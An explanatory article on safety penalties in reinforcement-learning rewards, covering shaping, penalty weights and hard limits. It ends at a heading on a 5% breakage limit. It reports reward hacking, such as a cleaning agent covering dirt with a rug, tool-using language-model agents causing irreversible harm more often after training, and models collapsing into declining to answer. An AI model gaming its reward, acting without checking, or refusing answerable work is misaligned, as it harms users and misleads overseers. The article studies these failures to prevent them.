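# Safety penalties in reinforcement learning rewards and how they are gamed

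## What is a safety penalty in a reward function?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and over many attempts its behaviour shifts towards whatever earns more. A safety penalty is a part of the reward that subtracts points when something harmful happens, such as a robot hitting a person or a treatment program choosing a dangerous dose. Engineers can add one by editing the scoring rule, without changing the learning algorithm. The weakness is that training responds only to the reward the code computes, which can rise while the harm continues.

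### A robot, a box and a vase

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. They wrote that if the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

The state is everything that affects what happens next, which here means where the robot, the box and the vase are, and whether the vase is still whole. An action is one move, such as a step in one of four directions. The policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state, and is now usually a trained neural network. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the robot delivers the box or runs out of time. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the goal of training is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

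Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting is one reason the vase is in danger. Suppose delivery earns 10 points, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and the straight route takes five steps while the detour takes nine. The return is 10 × 0.95⁴, or 8.15, for the straight route and 10 × 0.95⁸, or 6.63, for the detour. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the best policy takes the straight route through it.

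The designers can put a price on the vase. Let the cost, c, be a number that records how much unwanted behaviour occurred at a step: here 1 at the step when the vase breaks and 0 at every other. The penalised reward is then

r′ = r − λc

where r is the task reward and λ (lambda) is the penalty weight, the number of points that each unit of cost takes away. The product λc is the penalty term. If the vase breaks on the third step, the straight route now returns 8.15 − 0.90λ, and the detour becomes the better choice once λ passes about 1.7. With λ at 1, a perfectly trained robot would still break the vase. With λ at 5 it would walk round. (Designers can also set a ceiling on the expected cost and leave the price open, which is a different kind of problem.)

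### What a penalty can attach to

The formula leaves open what counts as cost, and the choice matters a good deal.

Like the vase penalty, the collision penalty in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) penalizes an outcome. Hao trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target behind two pillars, and the reward drops by 0.2 for every step the tip of the arm spends inside a pillar.

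A penalty can also apply to the action itself, regardless of its outcome. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) designs rewards for intensive-care treatment policies, which choose, for example, fluid volumes and doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward subtracts λ times a penalty that depends on the treatment given. If two treatments would bring the same patient to the same better condition, the gentler one scores higher.

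Time penalties are so common that people rarely think of them as penalties. Hao's arm loses 0.05 points per step, which discourages delay, and it also receives a continuing penalty for its distance from the target. These penalties interact with the safety terms. In Hao's preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and the policy without an extra safety term ended up colliding in 100% of training episodes. Hao treated this as a failure to learn and let later episodes continue after a collision. The time and distance penalties may have contributed, because an arm that has not yet learned to reach the target can stop them quickly by crashing.

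All of these penalties require somebody to name the harm in advance. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a room contains many things an agent could damage, including electrical sockets and walls, and that listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. A broader kind of penalty is based on the distance between what the agent brings about and some reference. The simplest version measures how far the present state is from the starting state, but this gives the agent a reason to resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better version compares the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy, such as having the robot stand still. But a passive policy is hard to define, since suddenly stopping isn't really passive if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The measured distance also depends on how the code represents the room. A spinning fan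 can be represented as either a constant feature or a constantly changing one.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the idea into a small test. An agent has to get past a box to reach its goal. The short route pushes the box down, where it cannot be moved back. A longer route pushes it to the right, where it can. The visible reward covers only the goal, so an agent that takes the longer route must have some general aversion to irreversible effects.

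### Shaping, and the bicycle that went in circles

Before engineers added terms to rewards for safety, they added them to speed up learning. A robot rewarded only for deliveries may wander for thousands of episodes before it happens to make one, so engineers added small rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) traces the practice from B. F. Skinner's 1930s work on operant conditioning, the training of animals by rewards and punishments, to the training of physical robots in the 1990s.

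The standard cautionary example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

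In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a row of positions that leads to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If it also earns 3 points for each step toward the goal, a step forward nets +2 and a step back nets −1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it moves forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, repeating this eventually earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

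Ng, Harada and Russell published the repair in 1999. Give every state a score, its potential Φ (phi), and let the shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ be the discounted change in that score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this does to the return, write out the first few shaping rewards with the discount that each one carries:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step, times γ: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
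- third step, times γ²: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive part of each line cancels the negative part of the next. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps only the two ends survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If every terminal state, meaning every state in which an episode can end, has a potential of zero, the leading term vanishes and the total is −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the episode began, so every policy from the same start gets the same addition and the ranking of policies is unchanged. The best policy under the shaped reward is therefore also the best policy for the original task. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

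If the potential on Klassen's row rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, a step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now loses 3, so the net result of a round trip is a loss of the 2 points deducted for moving. Individual steps around a loop can still earn shaping reward, but because the sum telescopes, a policy cannot raise its total by looping. Bahrpeyma warns against the slightly stronger claim, which people sometimes make, that a loop produces no shaping reward at all.

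The theorem requires the potential to be bounded in tasks that never end, so that discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero. In tasks that end, a potential that is not zero at the end can change the policy the agent learns, as Grześ showed in 2017. Conversely, if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

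Even when its conditions are met, the theorem concerns the best policy and reveals little about how an agent learns it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) points out that an unchanged best policy does not stop an agent from entering dangerous states while it learns. In current systems, the conditions often hold only loosely. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, borrows the potential-difference form for its intermediate rewards, but it then normalises rewards across groups of attempts and only approximates the value of a state. The paper therefore uses the theorem to justify the form of the reward and claims no guarantee for the whole procedure.

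### Why a safety penalty falls outside the guarantee

It would be convenient if a safety penalty could enjoy the same protection. Normally it cannot, and the vase shows why.

A vase penalty written as potential-based shaping does not deter the robot from breaking the vase. The potential is 0 while the vase is whole, −5 once it is broken, and 0 when the episode ends, as the theorem requires. With γ at 0.95, the step that breaks the vase brings a shaping reward of −4.75. The next step, with the vase already broken, brings +0.25, and the delivery that ends the episode brings +5. After discounting, the three rewards are −4.29, +0.21 and +4.07, which add up to zero, so the straight route through the vase is still the best one.

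The designers of the vase robot, however, want a different policy to be best. A safety penalty is meant to change which policy is best whenever the task reward alone favours a harmful one, so it cannot come with the theorem's guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

In Hao's robot-arm experiment, the arm cannot observe the pillars and can only learn roughly where they stand from the rewards of many episodes. With just a collision penalty, it learned to pass 9.6 mm from the surface on average, which was enough for pillars of the size used in training but not for thicker ones. Hao then added a penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar, which increases as the arm gets closer. Although it is called an "artificial potential field", this proximity penalty only penalizes the arm for being in certain places and gives no offsetting reward for leaving them. Hao also notes that it changes the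 optimal policy "by construction". The average clearance grew to 47.9 mm. When Hao thickened the pillars from a radius of 30 mm to 55 mm, the arms trained with the proximity penalty still reached the target without a collision in 89.4% of attempts, compared with 9.5% for those trained without it.

The same penalty also had unwanted side effects. Paths grew about 19% longer. At the end of training, with pillars of the original size, the arms with the penalty reached the target in 93.5% of attempts, compared with 99.0% for the arms without it. Most of the misses were at the far edge of the target area. This is probably a good tradeoff for a robot arm, but the penalty moved the policy away from some of the targets as well as the pillars, and no theorem establishes when the tradeoff stops being worthwhile.

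A dose penalty can even make it optimal to give no treatment at all. The reward that Xu and colleagues use has two parts, a discounted change in a health score, in exactly the potential-difference form, and a penalty for treatment. There is no separate reward for survival. Over a hospital stay, the health part adds up to the discounted final score minus the initial score, which favours policies that leave patients in better condition. But if an engineer followed the textbook rule and set the final potential to zero, the health part would become a constant, and the policy could increase the total reward only by reducing treatment. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from the theorem. They note that it presumes a basic reward that already defines ideal behaviour. In their case that would be mortality, which they consider too sparse and too narrow a measure of recovery.

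Rewards built from many small terms carry the same risk, but it is harder to see. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines reward functions written by language models, some of which include penalties for standing still, and acknowledges that they carry no such guarantee. It adds that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes, because the agent collects it more times.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

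"Objective" can mean either the true objective or the proxy reward. The true objective is what the designers want, such as a delivered box and an undamaged room, whether or not anybody can write it down or measure it. Training needs a reward that can be computed, so the designers code a proxy reward, which includes the penalty term, to stand in for the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists the usual sources of a proxy reward for language models: human ratings, ratings by another model, or a program that checks the output. According to the survey, a higher proxy score tends to go with real quality early in training. Under strong optimisation, the proxy score can rise without a matching improvement in quality.

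Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, and so switches off its camera or covers the mess up. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a simple version of this robot in a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells, a bin, and a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. Trained on the sensor reading, with potential-based shaping to guide it, the agent finished with a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24 and had put nothing in the bin. The shaping neither caused this failure nor could fix it, because it does not change which policy is best for the sensor reward.

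Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the agent covered dirt or ended an episode still holding some, and added demonstrations of genuine cleaning. The new agent got the same sensor score, used no rugs, and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. But it ended its final run still holding one piece, which the penalty was meant to discourage. The agent improved, but this was a toy world with one fixed layout, and Osei knew both tricks in advance and could penalize each.

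*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal definition of reward hacking that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022: a proxy is hackable if it ever ranks one policy above another that is truly better. The informal definition is enough to distinguish reward hacking from some similar-looking failures.

One of these is a penalty that is merely too weak. The robot with λ at 1 breaks the vase, loses one point, and still earns more reward than it would by avoiding the vase. The penalty is recorded correctly, but the designers set it too low. Hao's collision penalty was somewhat similar. A step inside a pillar was penalized as much as four steps of delay, so cutting through could lose less reward than a long detour. Raising the penalty works in the vase example, but it did much less for Hao's arm. A penalty 25 times larger left the average clearance at about 10 mm, and one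 50 times larger brought it to 17 mm, with wide variation between training runs. A collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar, so a larger one gives an arm that no longer touches the surface little reason to move further away. With reward hacking in the strict sense, a larger penalty can have no effect, because the harm is never recorded. A robot that hides the broken vase from the sensor that counts breakages receives no penalty at any λ.

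Coding errors are a separate problem. If a programmer types a plus where the minus before λ should be, the robot will seek out vases to break, because the code doesn't match the formula the designers agreed on. *AI Safety 101*, an introductory text, also distinguishes a reward that fails to capture what people want from a buggy implementation of a sound one, though it notes that an agent may exploit either. The distinction is not always clear. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into exploiting the scoring rule and exploiting glitches or omissions in the training environment, but calls the boundary fuzzy because the rules and environment together make up the task.

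An agent that has not finished learning can also look as if it is reward hacking. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, has a small task with a pit that the agent ought to avoid. If the pit holds a reward of 20 points, heading for it is the best policy, so the fault is in the reward. If it holds 5 points, the best policy still avoids the pit, but a partly trained agent heads for it anyway. The only way to tell these cases apart is to compute the best policy for the reward as written and compare it with what the agent does. The tool's makers admit that they first mistook the 5-point case for reward hacking.

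That comparison is easy in a toy world but harder in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a policy from recorded decisions, such as hospital records, without trying new actions. Xu and colleagues work this way because testing a doubtful reward on patients would be unethical, which also means that nobody can watch the resulting policy act before judging it. Training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks a language model's answers and gives the reward for reinforcement learning, has a different difficulty. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), for instance, the checker is Lean, a language in which a computer can confirm every step of a mathematical proof. Such a reward is hard to dispute on what it checks, but it does not measure anything else in the model's output unless somebody adds a term for it.

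## Why is the size of a penalty so hard to set?

Even if the code records every broken vase and the robot can't hide one, the designers still have to choose the penalty weight λ. In the vase example, any weight above about 1.7 worked, but only because the detour was perfectly safe. If the detour also carries some risk, a weight can be too large as well as too small, and sometimes no weight works.

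### The delivery example

Say the robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 0.5 for each move. The short route takes 4 moves and has a 10% chance of breaking the vase. The long route takes 12 moves and has a 1% chance. The robot can also stand still, which costs nothing and breaks nothing. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

- short route: 10 − 2 − 0.1λ, or 8 − 0.1λ
- long route: 10 − 6 − 0.01λ, or 4 − 0.01λ
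- standing still: 0

The long route beats the short one when 0.09λ is more than 4, so λ has to be above about 44. It beats standing still when 0.01λ is less than 4, so λ has to be below 400. The robot takes the short route if λ is below this range and stands still if λ is above it.

A range of 44 to 400 leaves plenty of room, but it depends on numbers that have nothing to do with the vase. Here is what happens when a delivery is worth less:

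| Points for a delivery | Short route is best | Long route is best | Standing still is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | λ below 44 | λ from 44 to 400 | λ above 400 |
| 7 | λ below 44 | λ from 44 to 100 | λ above 100 |
| 6.3 | λ below 43 | never | λ above 43 |

With a delivery worth 6.3 points, the long route returns only 0.3 before any penalty, so a weight of 30 is enough to make it worse than doing nothing. The short route still beats it until λ reaches 44. As λ rises, the robot therefore switches straight from the short route to standing still. (There is a general proof that some trade-offs lie beyond the reach of any weight, which is one argument for a hard limit.)

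Changing the other terms has similar effects. If an engineer raises the charge per move from 0.5 to 0.8 to make the robot hurry, the long route is again not the best choice at any λ. The risk estimate matters just as much. If the short route breaks the vase 2% of the time instead of 10%, the long route matches its score only when λ reaches 400, and above that value standing still scores best. To choose λ by calculation, the designers would need to know how often the vase breaks under policies the robot has not learned yet.

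### What a weight stands for

The penalty weight, λ, is an exchange rate between task points and cost, and neither has a natural unit. If the code records a broken vase as a cost of 2 instead of 1, λ has to halve to leave the policy unchanged. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) shows this with an agent that explores a grid containing holes. Lowering the cost recorded for falling into a hole required a larger penalty parameter to get similar results.

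A penalty weight that suits one task may not suit another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) tested penalties on unsafe actions that a safeguard had to correct. Every weight it tried reduced the number of corrections on two tasks, but only the higher weights did so on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). A low weight worked best on a navigation task in which an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal.

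A penalty weight is easier to judge when it is translated into a level of risk. With λ at 100, the delivery robot earns more on average by taking a short route than by standing still as long as the chance of breakage is below 8%, the point at which its expected reward, 8 − 100 × 0.08, is zero. A designer who can't tell whether 100 is the right weight may still know whether breaking a vase on about one trip in twelve is acceptable.

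In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated how much crash risk published reward functions for self-driving cars allow. They compared three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway, or stays parked. The most risk a reward function allows is the crash probability at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

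Nine of the reward functions had enough detail for the calculation. Seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked, because the points for driving halfway, or for not standing still, outweighed the crash penalty. Even the strictest of the nine allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, by a rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world standards. The others were for research systems. Their designers may never have meant the weights to express an acceptable risk, but a learning algorithm will still make the trades those weights imply.

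A penalty may have to be very large to imply the right level of risk. If a trip is worth 8 points and the designers accept one crash in 100,000 trips, the penalty for a crash has to be 800,000 points. This works in theory, but in training the agent learns from samples, which will hardly ever contain such a crash.

### Harms that are rare or far away

Even a 1% risk is hard to learn from. If the robot takes the long route 100 times, there is a 37% chance that it never breaks the vase, in which case λ has no effect on what it learns from those trips. If the vase does break, a large λ makes the robot's estimate of the average penalty jump. With λ at 300, the true average is 3 points per trip, but the average over a sample of 100 trips might be 0 or 6.

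Some training algorithms also reduce the effect of making a penalty larger. Developers often train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates a group of attempts at the same task and scores each against the others. The standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. A larger penalty increases the spread, so the division cancels most of the increase.

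Suppose a group of eight delivery attempts has six safe trips by the short route, one by the long route, and one breakage on the short route. With λ at 100, the standardised scores are 0.40 for each safe short trip, 0.27 for the long trip and −2.64 for the breakage. Raising λ to 800 only changes the breakage's score to −2.65, and the long trip still scores slightly below the safe short ones. If the group instead has seven short trips and one long one, and nothing breaks, the long trip scores −2.65, so the algorithm discourages it as strongly as it discouraged the breakage. If each short trip has a 10% risk of breakage, a group of eight short trips has no breakage about 43% of the time.

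Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, found this pattern in language-model agents that use software tools. They built 1,295 tasks in which the user's request is harmless, but in about 12% of episodes a hidden hazard means that acting without checking first can cause irreversible damage. Checking slightly lowers the agent's reward. The model Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6% of the hazardous episodes before training and in 99.7% after GRPO. On a second set of tasks, harm rose from 31.2% to 86.3%. Dong and colleagues then multiplied the negative rewards by 4 and by 8. Most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation, and even where violations fell, the agents did not check more often. Their own method reduced harm by changing how training combines the rewards, which no choice of λ does. It gives the worst attempts in each group exponentially more influence, and harm fell to 66.5% on the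 first set and to zero on the second.

Discounting also shrinks delayed penalties. With a discount factor γ of 0.97, a 100-point penalty 200 steps away is worth 100 × 0.97²⁰⁰ now, or about 0.23 points. With γ at 0.99 it is worth about 13, so raising γ by 0.02 makes the same penalty count nearly sixty times as much. Engineers usually choose γ to help the agent learn the task, and may not notice that they have also changed how much a distant harm counts.

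### How agents learn to do nothing

The calculations so far have compared fully trained policies. But an agent performs badly for a long time early in training, and a penalty that suits a skilled agent can severely disrupt a beginner's learning.

A half-trained delivery robot might succeed in half its attempts, use eight moves in each and break the vase in 30% of them. Its expected return is then 5 − 4 − 0.3λ, or 1 − 0.3λ, so standing still, which returns 0, is better once λ exceeds 3.3. The careful route is the best policy when λ is between 44 and 400, but any weight in that range makes the robot's current behaviour much worse than standing still. If the robot responds by standing still, it stops gathering the experience it needs to learn the careful route.

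Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a realistic crash penalty, which their own standard calls for, could leave a car stuck in a policy of never moving. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The second option requires tuning the schedule of increases as well. Hao, who trained the robot arm, warns that a very large collision penalty may overwhelm the reward for reaching the target.

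A policy can avoid penalties by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026), which presents a method for penalising rule violations on the way to a rewarded outcome, calls this the inaction trap. When training used a penalty but no reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run. This is the extreme case, because without a task reward no policy can score higher than an inactive one that incurs no penalty. *RLVP* recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and pairing each penalty with some credit for doing what is required.

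For a language model that answers questions, doing nothing means replying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ, and "I don't know" earns 0. A rational agent answers whenever its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), but training doesn't reliably produce that agent. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used a small model that was right on 70.1% of the school mathematics problems it answered, so answering everything breaks even when λ is 2.34. That figure depends on the model's average accuracy, whereas a rational agent would judge each problem separately. They define collapse as answering at most 20% of the problems kept back for testing. No run collapsed when the payoffs favoured answering by this average measure, and every run collapsed when they favoured "I don't know" strongly enough.

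*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) explains how a model can get stuck answering almost nothing. The paper writes the probability of answering as σ(v), where v is a learned number and σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. If the model starts out answering nearly everything and loses points on average by doing so, training pushes v down. The probability changes with v at a rate of σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The learning signal therefore fades as the model stops answering. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the same factor weakens that pull.

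A penalty for wrongly declining can help, though designers then have two weights to balance against each other. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tried values of 0, −0.5 and −1 for answering "I don't know" to questions that had an answer. With no penalty, the model handled unanswerable questions best, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply and false refusals rose. A penalty of −1 gave higher accuracy and fewer false refusals than −0.5.

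### The SafeLife sweep

The best way to see how behaviour changes with the penalty's weight, λ, is to train many agents that differ only in λ. SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley built to test for side effects (*SafeLife 1.0*, 2019), is a convenient place to do this. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that even simple starting patterns can become complex and chaotic, so a small disturbance may spread. The benchmark therefore keeps the grid running after the episode and averages its state over a series of steps before measuring the damage (*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, 2020). It can also supply an impact penalty at each step during training.

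Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, from a company that makes software for tracking experiments, covers three SafeLife tasks. It scores the trained agents with the formula

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

In the first task, the agent has to fill marked squares with living cells without disturbing the green patterns in the way. Some values of the penalty weight λ gave moderately high reward and others gave few side effects, but none gave both. Every agent in the sweep had a negative score, so each did worse than an agent that never acts. That result depends partly on the 200 in the scoring formula, which somebody also had to choose.

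The second task, removing patterns, is easier. The agents earned high scores when λ was small, and its exact value in that range made little difference. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects then fell to nearly zero because the agents had stopped pursuing the reward. Between the high scores and this point, both performance and safety were poor. This resembles the 6.3-point row of the delivery table, where no penalty size makes the careful policy score highest. But a sweep only shows which policies the agents learned. A careful policy might have scored well here, with the agents giving up before they learned it.

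In the third task, navigation, the agent only has to reach an exit. Some of the patterns on the way are fragile, and others recover from being disturbed. Changing γ had only a weak effect on the score. Increasing the penalty weight λ reduced side effects, but the damage stayed substantial at every setting, and no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones. A larger penalty doesn't help much if the agent can't tell which actions will incur it.

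In the sweep, the experimenters also chose γ to suit the pattern-creation task. They kept it at 0.97 because the agents often accidentally destroyed their new patterns later. With a higher γ, the later loss would have counted about as much as the gain, and the agents would not have created any patterns.

A large penalty can make an agent safer without paralysing it. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a path that deliberately swings outside its permitted lane. With a low penalty, the vehicle stayed safe in 1.8% of episodes. With a high one, it stayed safe in all 10,000, but its typical sideways distance from the path rose from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. A different method, which corrects each action so that a safe fallback always remains available, was also safe every time and stayed within 0.53 metres, so the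 high penalty led to about twice the tracking error that complete safety required in these tests. The effect of a large penalty on accuracy varies from task to task. On a quadrotor flying a loop under a height limit, the high penalty raised the share of safe episodes from 47.3% to 99.9% and increased the position error only from 1.00 to 1.14 metres.

### Penalties that pile up

Designers often add penalties one at a time, as each new fault appears. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes how this went wrong with Walter, a prototype that trained a small language model to write social media posts about news articles. In an early run, the model began producing the same bland post, a title and a link, in all eight attempts at each article. Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for similar posts. The model then repeated phrases within a post, so they penalised that too.

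The list of penalties grew to include up to 0.3 points for echoing the prompt, 0.1 for lack of variety, up to 0.2 for repetition, 0.2 for certain patterns and 0.2 for an empty reply. Typical positive rewards were between 0.1 and 0.8. The model turned to copying text, first from its prompts, then from the standing instructions it received with every task, then from anything familiar. Krishnan and Evans concluded that original writing risked several penalties at once, so copying had become the safest choice. They cut the penalties by 60 to 75% and recommend that the combined maximum not exceed half of a typical positive reward.

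The totals they report are inconsistent. They first give 0.85 points as the harmful total, then give 0.85 as the total after the repair, down from 2.8. The listed items add up to as much as 1.0, which matches neither total. A repaired total of 0.85 would also exceed their own limit of half a typical reward, which is at most 0.4. They also rewrote the instructions the model was copying and ran no comparison to separate the effects of the two changes. Their account of penalties overwhelming a reward is believable, but the numbers are too unreliable to use as a guide for other systems.

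*TherapyGym* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison from training therapy chatbots. The reward combined a score for therapeutic skill with a penalty for safety violations, and the paper tested penalty weights (λ) of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. It adopted 0.1, which gave a violation rate of 0.13, compared with 0.43 without a penalty. At 0.2, only twice the adopted weight, and at 1.0, the total reward often turned negative early in training, which destabilised learning and limited exploration.

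### Tuning by trial and error

Engineers usually pick a weight, train an agent, look at what it does and adjust. All eight of the self-driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reported that 92% of the 24 experts surveyed had too. The resulting reward may suit only one particular training set-up.

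Booth and colleagues tested this on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent tries to avoid hunger for as much of a 200-step episode as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. Then they changed the discount factor and ranked the functions again.

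The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward function, the agent was well fed for 5,000 to 20,000 steps over the whole of training at γ = 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 at γ = 0.8. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, had a similar effect on the rankings, with a correlation of 0.11.

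Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward for this task. Under 53% of the submitted rewards, the best policy was wrong for at least some placements of the food and water. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy cases, 68% had discarded a reward that did much better with another standard algorithm.

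Most participants (83%) set the numbers by asking how good each state was by itself. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The order is sensible, but the agent collects 0.3 points for every step it is hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy is to stay by the water and drink for the entire episode. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. Designers who set a penalty by how bad an event feels can make the same mistake, because the penalty's effect depends on its size relative to everything the agent could collect over an episode.

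These experiments used one toy task and no safety penalty, so the exact percentages may not carry over, but the sensitivity probably does. It also appears in policies for setting hospital ventilators. An engineer who finds a good λ and then changes the algorithm, the discount or the task reward will probably need to search again.

### Calculating a penalty that is large enough

If trial and error is this fragile, it would be better to compute the weight. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves, under certain assumptions, that when the agent can avoid failure completely, any penalty above some finite threshold makes every optimal policy safe, and that these policies earn as much reward as safety allows. The threshold depends on the reward function, the discount rate and the longest time that can pass before an unavoidable failure occurs. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the result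 to agents that also earn a bonus for keeping their actions varied. For these agents, a large enough penalty can push the risk below any chosen level.

According to the first theorem, a larger penalty never spoils the best policy, which is why the vase robot with the perfectly safe detour had no upper limit on λ. The delivery robot has an upper limit because even its careful route is risky, so it can avoid breakage completely only by standing still.

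Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that also works when some risk is unavoidable. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible. Their Minmax penalty is the reward to give on entering an unsafe state:

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards in the task. D, the diameter, is the longest average time that any policy under consideration takes to finish, from any starting state. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference between any two policies in the chance of a safe ending, with each pair compared in the state where they differ most. Entering the unsafe state might give an agent a higher total reward than continuing a long episode of negative rewards, so the penalty has to grow with the possible length. It has to be larger still if the choice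 of policy barely affects the risk. Any reward for the unsafe state below the formula's value makes the best policy safe, whatever the other rewards are.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. It requires that rewards are not discounted, that the unsafe states are known in advance, and that entering one ends the episode. Every policy under consideration must eventually finish, which excludes standing still, and any policy that never finishes must have an unboundedly bad return.

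The delivery example shows why that matters. Suppose a breakage now ends the episode and the robot has to choose one of the two routes. The rewards run from −0.5 for an ordinary move to 9.5 for the move that delivers the box, D is about 12, and C is 0.09. The formula gives a penalty of about 1,300 points, but about 35 would be enough to make the long route best. The formula's value is therefore sufficient here but far larger than necessary, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as the exact threshold below which every penalty fails. If the robot can stand still without losing points, as it could before, a penalty of 1,300 makes standing still the best policy. The designers could fix this by deducting 0.5 points for every step, whether or not the robot moves.

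Calculating D and C requires knowledge of every policy, so in practice the agent estimates the penalty as it learns. It uses the difference between the lowest and highest returns it currently predicts from any state, and sets C to 1, its value in an environment without randomness. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles, where any collision ends the episode. Over ten runs, the robot failed far less often with this method than with an ordinary learning algorithm or two that work with cost limits, but it also earned less reward. They also tested fixed penalties from 0 to 5 points on a small grid with lava. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned estimate balanced safety and learning speed well.

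The method doesn't settle how much safety is worth. It treats every unsafe state as equally bad and minimises the risk of reaching one, however much that hurts performance on the task, which made the trained robots very cautious. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty down for lesser harms, but then somebody again has to decide how heavily to penalise each harm.

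## Would a hard limit work better than a penalty?

An acceptable rate of breakages is easier to judge than how many points to deduct for each one. Designers can therefore set that rate as a limit and look for the policy that earns the most while staying within it, without choosing λ by hand. The usual algorithms still adjust a λ internally, and they can only limit the harm that the code records.

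The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an agent's task: its states, actions, rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another.) The constrained version keeps cost separate from reward:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected task return, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit.

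### A 5% limit on breakages

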